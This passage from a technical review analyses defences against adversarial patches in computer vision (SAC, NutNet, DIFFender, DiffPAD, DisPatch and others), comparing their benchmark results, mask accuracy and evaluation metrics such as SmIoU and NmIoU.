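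Suppressing the feature constantly did so much damage that the feature must also matter for normal behaviour, or at least overlap with features that do. The researchers tested one patch per model and only intermittent attacks, whereas a printed sticker stays in view. They say that tests with unseen attacks and physical robots are still needed.

### How unfamiliar is an "unseen" patch?

Most of these studies report good results on unseen patches, but those patches are often closely related to the training examples. Ad-YOLO's AP fell only slightly, from 79.70% on its training images to 77.82% on images with new people and new patches. The new patches were the 40 left over from the original 200. Since each attack run supplied ten patches, an unseen patch may be a slightly earlier or later version of one in the training set.

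In a somewhat harder test, SAC still scored above 40% on COCO against two attack methods that were not part of its training. But both methods can change pixels freely and need not produce natural-looking patches, and SAC found very few naturalistic patches in the comparison with PAD.

Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero on one of three attacks at a time and tested it on all three. The version trained on the attack that does the least harm to an undefended classifier generalised best. On each of the other two attacks, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the version trained on that attack. The versions trained on the other attacks did worse on the weakest one, with accuracy as low as 67.0%, compared with 77.4% for the version trained on it. The researchers suggest that the weakest attack makes subtler patches, and that a network that can find these can also find more obvious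 ones. If so, the difficulty of the training examples may matter as much as their number.

Kumar and Agarwal tested new patches and image noise together in *The Unseen Adversaries* (AISTATS 2026). They applied each of ten patches from a published collection to 4,000 clean photographs, giving 40,000 attacked images. Their detectors only decide whether an image contains a patch. Each detector extracts features with a standard network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer, and feeds them to a simple classifier such as a support vector machine.

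For the unseen test, a detector trained on clean images and a single patch was tested on the other nine patches. VGG16 features worked better for familiar patches, with accuracies of 97% to 100% for the two classifiers reported in detail, but the vision transformer generalised better to unseen ones. The detector that performs best on familiar patches may therefore be the wrong choice against new ones.

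Noise also made the patches more effective. The attack success rate against ResNet-18, one of the models the patches were designed to fool, rose from 46% without noise to 77–78% with each of three types of noise. Against ResNet-50, which the patches were not designed to fool, it rose from 7% to as much as 30%. Accuracy also fell, but the results table has no column for noise alone, so the noise itself may have caused some of that loss. The success rate is better evidence because it seems to count only the label chosen by the attacker, which noise alone would rarely produce. A noisy camera image can therefore help the attacker even if the patch looks less clear.

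### Retraining on more varied patches

The most informative test of generalisation is the retraining experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their APDE benchmark and tested them on two attacks that they had kept out of the training data, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. Both attacks optimise their patches to survive the way cloth bends. Zheng and colleagues repeated the training with two smaller datasets, APRICOT and GAP, which has 9,266 images of 25 types of patch. The AP for people after each defence was:

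| Unseen patch | Defence | Original | Trained on APRICOT | Trained on GAP | Trained on APDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCloak | SAC | 4.17 | – | 63.19 | 71.29 |
| AdvCloak | Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 14.43 | 21.04 | 22.36 |
| AdvCloak | NAPGuard | 52.21 | 43.85 | same as original | 73.16 |
| AdvTshirt | SAC | 34.27 | – | 45.06 | 64.47 |
| AdvTshirt | Ad-YOLO | 8.19 | 17.31 | 29.83 | 37.53 |
| AdvTshirt | NAPGuard | 50.21 | 41.27 | same as original | 70.89 |

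SAC's rise from 4.17 to 71.29 shows that it originally failed on AdvCloak mainly because of its training data. The same kind of network can find this patch after training on other patches. NAPGuard gained about 21 points on each unseen attack, so SAC isn't an isolated case.

The paper's headline gain of 15.09 points is an average over 21 scores, 15 of which are for attacks that were also in the training data. The gain averages 9.6 points on those 15 scores and 28.7 on the six for unseen attacks. Without SAC's result on AdvCloak, the average for unseen attacks would be 21.0.

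Ad-YOLO is the exception, gaining only 4 points on AdvCloak from the same data. This may be because Ad-YOLO is a version of YOLOv2, one of the two detectors for which Zheng and colleagues made the AdvCloak patches. YOLOv2 uses a single confidence value for each box, whatever the category, so a patch that lowers this value to hide a person may also hide the patch. But Ad-YOLO gained 29 points on AdvTshirt, which the researchers also made for YOLOv2, so this can't be the whole explanation.

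The experiment also doesn't show which property of the data matters. APDE has more images, more patches and more attack methods than GAP, and these may all contribute. On AdvCloak, SAC improved by 67 points, 59 of them with GAP's 25 types of patch. On AdvTshirt, it improved by 30 points, 11 of them with GAP and the rest with APDE. Patch placement differs too, since SAC's original training set had patches at random positions, while APDE's hiding patches are on people, as in the test.

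The texture attack TC-EGA gives further evidence that a network can miss a garish patch if its appearance is unfamiliar. TC-EGA's patches are not designed to look natural, but Zheng and colleagues found that those made for YOLOv2 were unusually far from other patches by FID, a measure of distance between sets of images. NAPGuard's AP on YOLOv2 was 47.48 with these patches and 72.87 with T-SEA's.

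Neither of the unseen attacks is designed to look natural, however. The retrained networks also did better on the naturalistic attacks GNAP and DM-NAP, but patches from both were in the training data. It is still an open question whether a network can learn to find a new kind of naturalistic patch.

The experiment is also weak evidence about printed patches. Because APDE's images are all composites, a network could have learned to recognise traces of the pasting, such as unnaturally sharp borders. Training on APRICOT, the only one of the three training sets described here as photographs of printed patches, lowered NAPGuard's scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's limitations, and it is small and contains only creating attacks. But printed patches may also look too different from pasted ones to be good training for a test made up entirely of pasted patches. Testing the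 APDE-trained networks on APRICOT's photographs would help settle the question, but the comparison does not include this test.

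## Can a model of clean images show what does not belong?

A network that learns from examples of patches depends on which patches its designers collected. Another approach is to train a model only on clean images and have it reproduce each new picture. It should copy ordinary content well and a patch badly, so the places where the copy differs most from the input probably belong to a patch. If $x_i$ is the colour of pixel $i$ and $G(x)_i$ its colour in the copy, the reconstruction error is

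$$e_i = \|x_i - G(x)_i\|$$

If the model reconstructs a grey wall pixel with a value of 120 as 122, the error is 2, while a patch pixel of 240 reconstructed as 170 has an error of 70.

This approach fails if the model copies its input too well. A model that returned its input unchanged would have an error of 0 everywhere, including on the patch. Designers therefore withhold some of the image's information from the model, for example by compressing the image, adding noise or hiding some of the pixels. The model then has to fill in what is missing from what it has learned about clean images.

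### NutNet: an autoencoder that copies patches badly

An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to reduce an image to a shorter list of numbers and another, the decoder, to rebuild the image from that list. In *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020) tested an autoencoder-based detector on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs of objects. The detector remained partly effective against attackers who had adapted to it, but it tended to perform worse on more complex images, probably because a model that can reproduce more varied content can also reproduce more patches.

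Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, reduced the variety by working on small pieces of each image. Their program, NutNet, splits a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks, each 13 pixels wide, and the autoencoder processes each block separately. They chose this size because the smallest effective patches in earlier attacks were about a thirtieth of the image's height. Smaller blocks would catch smaller patches but cause more false alarms.

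Small blocks also help with distant patches. An upright patch 16 pixels wide, like the 40 cm board at 9 metres, fills at least 38% of one block in NutNet's grid wherever it falls. This is a larger share than it can fill of the bigger blocks in LGS.

NutNet's autoencoder has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's segmenter. Lin and colleagues argue that even an autoencoder this small would learn to copy any input if it were trained on clean images alone. They therefore use "destructive training", in which they paste random noise, stretched and scaled into different patterns, onto clean images and train the autoencoder to turn these images into noise. The noise takes the place of adversarial patches, which are not used in training, so NutNet works best if patches resemble noise more than they resemble photographs.

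NutNet adds a pixel to the mask and turns it grey only if the pixel's own error and the average error of its block both exceed their thresholds. The block threshold discards isolated errors in clean areas, and the pixel threshold lets the mask follow the outline of a rotated patch.

When patches were rotated, shrunk or otherwise transformed, NutNet's mask covered 97% of the true patch area, compared with 53% for SAC and 39% for the entropy-based Jedi. This measure does not count clean pixels masked by mistake, and Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet tends to mistake background for patches. In their benchmark, NutNet lowered AP on clean images from 92.70 to 89.41 on average, and from 95.58 to 87.20 on YOLOv7. Lin and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.4%.

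Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the remaining damage any mask could prevent. They replaced each patch with a plain grey square of the same size, which is what a perfect grey mask would produce. The AP scores for people on YOLOv2, in per cent, were:

| Patch height relative to the diagonal of the person's box | Patch, no defence | Patch, NutNet | Grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
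| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

AP without any patch was 84.7%. NutNet therefore removes nearly all of the pattern's adversarial effect, and most of the remaining loss in AP comes from the patch blocking the view of the person. The largest patches leave so little of the person visible that even greying them out perfectly would not help much.

NutNet worked less well against naturalistic patches. Lin and colleagues tested each patch with and without blurring, rotation and shifting. On YOLOv2, NutNet raised AP under a conspicuous patch from 31.0% to 78.0% in one condition and from 21.8% to 78.6% in the other. Under a naturalistic patch, it raised AP from 63.7% to 70.8% and from 47.6% to 64.9%. The researchers enlarged some of the weaker patches by a quarter, but a grey square of that size leaves AP at 75.1%, so obstruction alone doesn't explain the lower scores. NutNet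 probably left part of the naturalistic patch in place, because a 13-pixel block of a dog's fur looks like any other fur and training on noise doesn't train the autoencoder to reject it.

### DIFFender: comparing two reproductions

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

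and the model learns to estimate the noise. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 the image is nearly intact, and when it is close to 0 almost only noise is left. The model can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. If it starts from a partly noisy photograph instead, it keeps the general layout and redraws the details in the style of its training images.

An earlier defence, DiffPure, used this to remove faint noise attacks. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that it didn't work on patches. With noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the patch remained, and with 0.7 and 0.9, the structure of the scene was lost. But at about 0.5, the background came back almost unchanged, while the patch area differed from one attempt to the next. This pattern held across 100 test images. DIFFender therefore finds the patch by comparing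 two reproductions with each other instead of comparing one with the input.

DIFFender adds noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5 and estimates the clean image in a single step, once with the text prompt "adversarial" and once with no text. These estimates are blurry, but the method uses only the difference between them. It calculates this difference three times, averages the results and applies a threshold to produce a mask. It then smooths the mask and widens it to extend slightly beyond the patch. The same diffusion model then fills the masked area, guided by the prompt "clean".

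Filling the region takes longer than finding the patch because it uses the full series of denoising steps. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), an extended account of DIFFender, argues that the average time is acceptable because few images contain an attack. This holds only if DIFFender rarely finds a patch in a clean image.

DIFFender can run with hand-written prompts, but Kang and colleagues also tune the prompts on eight attacked images with known patch positions. The tuned version does not rely on clean images alone, although it needs far fewer attacked images than SAC. The researchers suggest that the diffusion model handles patches poorly either because they are more complex than the noise in real photographs or because they are out of place in the scene. The second explanation would apply equally to a harmless sticker.

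In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, DIFFender lowered AP on clean images to 86.55, the worst of the nine defences compared. The researchers had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, so the original might do better.

### DiffPAD: estimating the patch's size first

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the image, then uses a diffusion model without text prompts to enlarge it and fill in the lost fine detail. Patches are sensitive to changes in resolution, so the patch area tends to change more than the rest of the image. One reconstruction is enough to locate the patch.

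DiffPAD then estimates the patch's size by counting the pixels whose change exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises linearly with the average change in the image. If 2,500 pixels exceed it, DiffPAD slides a window 50 pixels wide over the image and chooses the position that contains the most of these pixels. The diffusion model then redraws the contents of that window.

Fu and colleagues support their size estimate by proving that the change can't exceed a limit that grows linearly with the patch's area. This limit isn't enough to work out the area from the change, because a busy picture without a patch may also change a lot. The main evidence for the method is therefore an experiment with patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, in which the best threshold rose roughly linearly with the average change.

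On digital patches of those sizes, DiffPAD's window had an average IoU of 80% to 87% with the true patch. Under one attack, DiffPAD raised the Swin-V2 classifier's accuracy from 0.5% to 82.1%, compared with 83.4% on clean images without a defence. When the researchers skipped localisation and gave the classifier the whole reproduced image, accuracy was 72.9%. Redrawing the whole image can therefore remove the attack but leave accuracy about nine points lower than with localisation, because the diffusion model doesn't fully restore the detail lost when the image is shrunk.

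DiffPAD assumes that an image contains a single patch that fits in a square. Fu and colleagues say that irregular patches such as adversarial eyeglasses may not meet this condition. A picture of several people wearing patches, the usual test for person detectors, wouldn't meet it either.

### DisPatch: redrawing the image in two passes

DisPatch, the "regenerate and rectify" program by Ma and colleagues, doesn't need to know the number or shape of the patches. It scales the image to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into 32 by 32 cells, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. The cells alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. In one pass, a diffusion model fills all the "white" cells using the "black" ones as context, and in the other it does the reverse. With $m_0$ and $m_1$ as the two checkerboard masks and $\mathcal{D}$ as the diffusion model, the new image is

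$$\tilde I = m_0 \odot \mathcal{D}(I; m_0) + m_1 \odot \mathcal{D}(I; m_1), \qquad m_0 + m_1 = 1$$

The model needs at least two passes because each pass must leave some cells intact as context. But that context may include the patch. After scaling, a patch 60 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image spans between four and five cells, so a cell in its middle has patch on all four sides. This may be why patch-like patterns can remain visible in DisPatch's output. Ma and colleagues say these remnants no longer have an adversarial effect.

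DisPatch next calculates the distance between the old and new colour of each pixel, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and smooths the resulting map to reduce random variation. Suppose that a tiny image has the following smoothed distances:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.06 & 0.08 & 0.05 \\ 0.07 & 0.42 & 0.50 & 0.10 \\ 0.06 & 0.46 & 0.54 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.07 & 0.09 & 0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

A standard method called k-means sorts these values into two clusters. We can start with the lowest and highest values, 0.05 and 0.54, as the cluster centres and assign each pixel to the nearer one. The four middle pixels join the high cluster and the other twelve the low one. The centres then move to the averages of their clusters, 0.48 and about 0.08, which puts the dividing line halfway between them, at about 0.28. No pixel changes sides, so the process ends. DisPatch replaces the four middle pixels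 with their new versions and leaves the other twelve unchanged, including the one with a distance of 0.20.

This procedure needs no preset threshold, but it also has no way to conclude that an image is clean. Suppose that the distances in a picture without a patch are:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0.04 & 0.03 & 0.05 \\ 0.04 & 0.09 & 0.10 & 0.04 \\ 0.03 & 0.08 & 0.11 & 0.05 \\ 0.04 & 0.03 & 0.05 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

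The centres converge to about 0.04 and 0.095, and DisPatch again replaces the four middle pixels. Their distances are all smaller than 0.20, a distance that did not trigger replacement in the attacked picture. Two-way clustering always marks something unless all distances are equal. For the same reason, DisPatch might miss a subtle patch if a garish one in the same picture raises the upper centre enough.

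Ma and colleagues reply that a mistake does little harm because DisPatch replaces harmless content with similar content. On clean INRIA-Person images, average AP across three detectors was 95.1% with DisPatch and 93.9% without it. They attribute the gain to shared training data. The diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO, so redrawing parts of an image may make it more like the detectors' training images. The gain might disappear with a diffusion model trained on other images.

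Average recall, the share of people found across a range of IoU thresholds, fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. AP was measured only at the lenient threshold of 0.5, so the most likely explanation is that the detectors still find people but draw slightly less accurate boxes.

The researchers also measured how much each defence changed the areas outside the patches. The mean squared change was 0.0066 with PAD, 0.0024 with DisPatch and 0.0011 with NutNet, which greys out whatever it marks. But many slight changes can produce the same average as the loss of one small object, which would affect detection far more.

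### Grid size and sampling steps

The number of cells matters a great deal. These are the AP scores on YOLOv3, in per cent:

| Image | No defence | 16 × 16 cells | 32 × 32 cells | 64 × 64 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 87.5 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 49.8 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 74.7 |
| Naturalistic patch | 70.7 | 82.2 | 84.0 | 64.6 |
| Clothing texture | 74.7 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 73.4 |

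With a grid of 16 by 16 cells, one cell can cover a small object or a person's head, and the diffusion model may then leave it out. With 64 by 64 cells, DisPatch does more harm than good in three of the four rows. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the small cells, which they say provide too little context and leave a visible checkerboard pattern. Lack of context seems an unlikely cause, because half of the image stays visible at every setting. The drop on clean images fits the checkerboard pattern better. Smaller cells also bring the visible parts of a patch closer to the missing ones, which may help the model redraw the patch.

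The number of sampling steps, in which the diffusion model gradually removes noise, made almost no difference to AP. Under the conspicuous patch, AP was 90.3% with 5 steps, 89.6% with 10, 89.9% with 30 and 90.1% with 50, although 50 steps took about ten times as long as 5. Ma and colleagues suggest that with fewer steps the new image differs more from the patch, which makes the patch easier to find, but the scores are so close that the number of steps may not affect AP at all.

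In a small test, DisPatch also used a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, in place of the diffusion model. AP fell by only about 1% and average recall by 2%. DisPatch's success therefore seems to depend more on hiding and redrawing the cells than on using a diffusion model.

### Rare objects and ordinary-looking patches

A model of clean images measures only how well a picture fits its training images. When Fu and colleagues moved DiffPAD from general photographs to face recognition, they switched to a diffusion model trained on faces. A camera at a carnival or on a building site might also need its own model. Costumes, murals and unusual vehicles may be rare in the training images, and a defence could mark them as patches because the model reproduces them badly. NutNet would then grey them out, while DisPatch would replace them with something more typical.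 The clean-image tests on INRIA-Person and COCO are a weak measure of this problem because both collections mainly show everyday scenes.

Naturalistic patches cause the opposite problem. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several attacks that use latent diffusion models, the type DisPatch also uses, to make patches or other disturbances that fool object detectors. A diffusion model can readily produce the content of such a patch, so the defender's model may reproduce it well.

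Among patches made to fool Faster R-CNN, Zheng and colleagues measured larger FID distances from clean samples for two naturalistic attacks (156 and 159) than for three attacks that ignore appearance (91 to 127). These scores rest on very few patches, however. A picture of a dog may also differ from a street scene as a whole even though every small part of it looks ordinary, and NutNet examines only small parts.

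A model that uses the surroundings is more likely to detect that a dog is out of place on a shirt. Given only the shirt as context, it would probably fill the dog's area with more shirt. But DisPatch's checkerboard leaves half of the dog visible in each pass, which makes the missing half much easier to redraw.

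## How much of the image has to be cleaned?

Every method that finds patches has to set a boundary around the patch. A mask that is too small may leave enough of the patch to keep fooling the model, and one that is too large may erase the person or sign the model is supposed to recognise.

The two errors have different consequences. An opaque patch hides the surface behind it, so a defence loses no information by removing all of its pixels, as *Segment and Complete* (SAC) points out. Masking beyond the patch's border can remove useful information, depending on what is there. Losing a strip of wall hardly matters, but losing a person's head may. The best mask for a printed patch therefore usually covers the whole patch and as little else as possible. Under a light overlay, some of the surface is still visible, so masking the whole disturbed area also removes information about that surface.

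### What the leftover pixels can do

Tests by Xu and colleagues on aerial photographs suggest that the few pixels PatchZero misses at a patch's edge can lower the classifier's accuracy. The patches cover 9% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, or about 5,900 pixels. When the patches targeted only the classifier, PatchZero missed 0.2% of the patch pixels, about 12 per patch, and accuracy was 85.0%. When they also targeted PatchZero, it missed 1.2%, about 71 per patch, and accuracy fell to 76.4%. With the true mask, accuracy was 87.2%.

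Patches that PatchZero missed entirely can explain only a little of this loss. Even if all the missed pixels had come from such patches, PatchZero would have missed only about 1.2% of the patches, but accuracy was 10.8 points lower than with the true mask. PatchZero doesn't seem to have erased more of the scene either, since 99.1% of the pixels it marked belonged to a patch in both tests. Most of the errors therefore probably came from images in which it had found nearly the whole patch.

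In another experiment, much larger remnants of the patch were harmless. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes a defence for classifiers that can replace a randomly chosen part of the suspected region instead of all of it. An attack aimed at one particular label often fails before the whole patch has been replaced. When attackers knew about the defence, masking half of the patch left their success rates at 28% to about 60%, while masking three quarters brought them close to zero.

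A patch in the *Jujutsu* tests had to produce one chosen label on any picture, whereas Xu and colleagues computed a new patch for each picture and counted any wrong label as a success. The attacker's task is much easier in the second case, so a smaller remnant of the patch may be enough. A success rate near zero in the *Jujutsu* tests means only that the classifier no longer gave the attacker's label, and its answer may still have been wrong.

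No comparable experiment with object detectors seems to have been published. The results might well differ, because a hiding attack has to suppress every candidate box on a person and could fail sooner once part of the pattern is gone. Such an experiment would also help interpret the localisation recall that Jing and colleagues report for PAD, because their threshold is half of the patch and the other half can evidently still work, at least against a classifier.

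### Margins, outlines and squares

PatchZero enlarges its mask by a few pixels to cover missed edges. A margin of 3 pixels on each side adds 21% to the area of a 60-pixel square. On a patch 16 pixels wide, like the 40 cm board at 9 metres, the same margin adds 89%. The person also looks smaller at that distance, so the extra pixels cover a larger share of the person.

PAD takes its borders from SAM's outlines, so its mask can follow a sticker's edge exactly even if the heat map is full of gaps. But PAD removes an outlined region only if more than half of it is hot, and then it removes the whole region. It would remove all of a 3,600-pixel sticker if 1,900 of the pixels were hot, but none of it if only 1,700 were.

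ODDR, the outlier method, centres a square mask on the most suspicious fragment, which may not be at the centre of the patch. If that fragment is 10 pixels off centre both horizontally and vertically, a 60-pixel-wide mask covers only 2,500 of the 3,600 pixels in a patch of the same size. Covering the whole patch would require an 80-pixel-wide mask, with an area of 6,400 pixels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues first tried filling the mask with its average colour. They write that this works well when the mask fits the patch closely, but a broader mask may lose valuable information. They therefore prefer to reduce the detail inside the mask, so that a loose fit does less harm.

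### SAC's shape completion

SAC uses an assumption about the patch's shape to fill in what its segmenter misses. Let $\hat M$ be the segmenter's mask, $M$ the true patch mask and $C$ the completed mask. The distance $d$ between two masks is the number of pixels at which they differ, so it counts both missed patch pixels and background pixels marked by mistake. SAC's designers wanted a completed mask that meets this condition:

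$$\text{if } \frac{d(\hat M, M)}{|M|} \le \gamma, \text{ then } C \text{ covers every pixel of } M$$

With $\gamma = 0.15$, for example, the completed mask will still cover the whole patch if the segmenter's errors total no more than 15% of the patch's area.

Suppose that the patch is a square and that its side $s$ is known. SAC considers every possible position of such a square and keeps those that differ from $\hat M$ by at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. It then masks every pixel that lies in at least one of the squares it has kept. If the segmenter's errors are within the limit, the true patch is one of these squares, so the mask covers it. No smaller mask would meet the condition. Any of the squares might be the true patch, and leaving out one of its pixels would break the condition in that case. (The certified defence in *PatchCleanser* (2021) uses a related condition, under which at least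 one mask in a set must cover the whole patch.)

The distance to a candidate square depends only on its overlap with $\hat M$. If $k$ marked pixels lie inside the square,

$$d = s^2 + |\hat M| - 2k$$

If the segmenter misses the top two pixels in the left column of a 4 by 4 patch and marks only the other 14, then $d = 16 + 14 - 2k$.

| Candidate square | Marked pixels inside, $k$ | Distance, $d$ | $d/16$ |
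|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 14 | 2 | 0.125 |
| One column to the right | 12 | 6 | 0.375 |
| One row down | 11 | 8 | 0.500 |
| One column to the left | 10 | 10 | 0.625 |
| One row up | 10 | 10 | 0.625 |

With $\gamma = 0.15$, only the true square qualifies, and SAC masks exactly its 16 pixels. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the square one column to the right also qualifies. Together the two squares cover five columns and four rows, so SAC masks 20 pixels. With $\gamma = 0.1$, no square qualifies and SAC masks nothing, although the segmenter found 14 of the 16 pixels.

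A square 100 pixels wide has 100,489 possible positions in a 416-by-416-pixel image, so checking every position pixel by pixel would take about a billion comparisons. SAC instead makes a table of running totals, which gives the number of marked pixels in any square from four entries. The time needed then grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

### When the size is unknown

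If the patch's size is unknown, SAC repeats the procedure for each size on a list and combines the masks. The result is again the smallest mask that meets the condition, if the true size is on the list. For COCO photographs, the list is 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels.

A single value of $\gamma$ doesn't work well for every image. If it is too low, SAC may miss a patch that the segmenter has largely found, and if it is too high, the mask spreads over many neighbouring positions. At $\gamma = 1$ it would cover the entire image even if the segmenter had marked nothing. SAC therefore starts low and raises $\gamma$ in up to 15 steps,

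$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,t-1}$$

which gives 0.10, 0.37, 0.559 and so on up to 0.994. It stops at the first value that produces a mask. If none does, it assumes that there is no patch. In the 4-by-4 example, nothing qualifies at 0.10. At 0.37, only the true square does, since the next one just misses with 0.375.

A patch whose size is not on the list gets a looser mask. If the segmenter marks a 60-pixel square patch perfectly and $\gamma = 0.37$, every 75-pixel square that contains the patch qualifies, with a distance of 0.36, but no 50-pixel square does. Together, the qualifying squares form a mask 90 pixels wide, so SAC removes 8,100 pixels to clean a patch of 3,600.

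Stopping at the first mask can also leave the mask far too small. If the segmenter finds only a 50×50-pixel corner of a 100×100-pixel patch, that corner matches a 50-pixel square perfectly, so the search ends at $\gamma = 0.10$ and about 73% of the patch remains. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the segmenter's error is 75% of the patch's area, far above the $\gamma$ at which the search stopped. But it means the user can't rely on the highest $\gamma$ in the series as the error that SAC tolerates.

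The formula also assumes one patch per image, as in the designers' tests. With two patches of equal size, even a perfect segmentation differs from either square by the area of the other, a relative distance of 1, which no permitted value of $\gamma$ allows. For patches of unknown shape, SAC combines the completed mask with the segmenter's original one, so it still removes everything the segmenter found. The designers trained the segmenter only on squares and report strong results with this version on round, rectangular, triangular and other patches.

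Completion raised AP under attack by 2.1 to 3.5 points on COCO, depending on the patch size. On xView's overhead images it added 3.8 to 6.7 points, a large gain when clean AP is only 27.2%. But all of these patches were squares of sizes on the list, so they fit the method's assumptions perfectly.

The designers chose the series of $\gamma$ values by trying 48 combinations of settings on 200 xView images. AP on clean images was 23.0% or 23.1% with every combination. With patches 100 pixels wide, AP ranged from 12.1% to 17.9%, and the lowest scores all came from searches that stopped after five steps. At least on these images, stopping early and masking nothing reduced AP more than accepting a loose mask.

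### Do tighter masks defend better?

In the APDE benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best by a wide margin, but NutNet, with only average localisation, left the lowest attack success rate. The table shows how closely three defences matched the patches from five attacks (IoU in per cent, pooled over all images) and how many points of AP each defence recovered.

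| Attack | NAPGuard: IoU | AP gain | PAD: IoU | AP gain | NutNet: IoU | AP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 77.18 | 42.64 | 23.88 | 36.98 | 18.05 | 31.46 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 65.18 | 40.47 | 21.35 | 34.47 | 20.80 | 38.43 |
| TC-EGA (texture) | 49.23 | 23.79 | 21.38 | 28.37 | 43.79 | 35.75 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 10.59 | 7.78 | 25.45 | 9.67 | 38.86 | 7.02 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 35.01 | 2.78 | 18.60 | 13.36 | 13.04 | 10.09 |

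Against DM-NAP, PAD has about half of NAPGuard's IoU but recovers nearly five times as much AP. One reason may be that opposite errors can have the same IoU. For a patch of 3,600 pixels, a mask that covers 864 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 0.24, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch and 11,400 background pixels. The first mask leaves three quarters of the patch in place. The second removes the whole patch, and the background it also removes is about 7% of a 416-by-416-pixel image, which may do no harm if those pixels show a wall.

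Against the T-SEA attack, SAC's IoU was 21.22%, only slightly lower than PAD's, but SAC recovered 12.22 points of AP while PAD recovered 36.98. In the study's sample masks, SAC's tend to be small and lie mostly on the patch, while PAD's tend to include background.

Pooling may also explain part of NAPGuard's result on DM-NAP. A defence that marks a third of the patches perfectly and misses the rest has a pooled IoU of about 33%, but it can protect only the people wearing the patches it found. A defence that removes every patch, but with masks five times the patch's area, has a pooled IoU of only 20%.

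Zheng and colleagues conclude that localisation accuracy is unsuitable for comparing defences, and that the AP of the attacked object is highly consistent with defence performance. The second point is true almost by definition, because AP is one of their measures of performance. The first is slightly overstated. For each of the five attacks, ranking the six defences with published figures by IoU and by AP gain gives a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.83, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. These values are rough with only six defences, but a better mask does tend to go with a better defence, although mask accuracy doesn't reliably identify the best one.

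A test on robots gave a more favourable result for tight masks. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) protects a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The program searches for places that keep attracting the model's attention, discounting the arm and gripper, whose positions it knows. It then tries several edits on each suspicious region. It gives preference to edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model's next action less uncertain, and it leaves the image unchanged if no edit passes its checks. This comes close to minimal cleaning because the program selects edits by their effect on the model, though attention and certainty are only substitutes for knowing the right action.

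Under the main attack, the robot never completed its tasks without a defence. It succeeded in 52.92% of attempts with RECLAIM and 40.83% with a faster version of PAD. RECLAIM's masks had an average IoU of 50.83% and altered 6.87% of the image, while PAD's had an IoU of 37.69% and altered 10.96%. Excess masking may do more harm to a robot than to a person detector, because the gripper and the object it has to grasp are often close together. But RECLAIM also selects a treatment for each region and updates it as the arm moves, so the tighter masks may account for only part of the 12-point difference.

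### Two ways to average

Zheng and colleagues call the pooled score SmIoU and the average of the separate image scores NmIoU. For $N$ images, with $TP_n$ correctly marked patch pixels in image $n$, $FP_n$ wrongly marked background pixels and $FN_n$ missed patch pixels,

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}, \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{TP_n}{TP_n + FP_n + FN_n}$$

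They suggest comparing the two scores to see whether a defence tends to mark background. SmIoU, the pooled score, is higher than NmIoU for SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet, and lower for the other defences, including PAD. They attribute SAC's higher SmIoU to its better performance on large patches, which count for more in the pooled score, and PAD's lower SmIoU to the large areas of background it wrongly marks.

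This works in some cases but not in others. Suppose that one image has a patch of 10,000 pixels and another a patch of 400, and consider three defences:

| Defence | IoU, large patch | IoU, small patch | NmIoU | SmIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 8,000 pixels of the large patch, 40 of the small one and no background | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Marks both patches fully, plus 30,000 background pixels in the first image and 100 in the second | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
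| Marks both patches fully, plus 5,000 background pixels in each image | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The first two defences behave as Zheng and colleagues describe. The third, like the first, has a higher SmIoU than NmIoU, even though it marks a lot of background and the first marks none. This happens because SmIoU is an average of the image scores weighted by the combined area of the patch and the mask. It exceeds NmIoU whenever a defence does better on the images where that area is large, whatever kind of error it makes on the others. NutNet, for example, has a higher SmIoU than NmIoU, although the same researchers found that it tends to mistake background for patches. Reporting missed patch pixels and wrongly marked background separately would distinguish the two errors directly.

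### Large patches and small ones

Larger patches are easier to locate but harder to defend against. In the benchmark, SmIoU rose with patch size while AP after defence fell.

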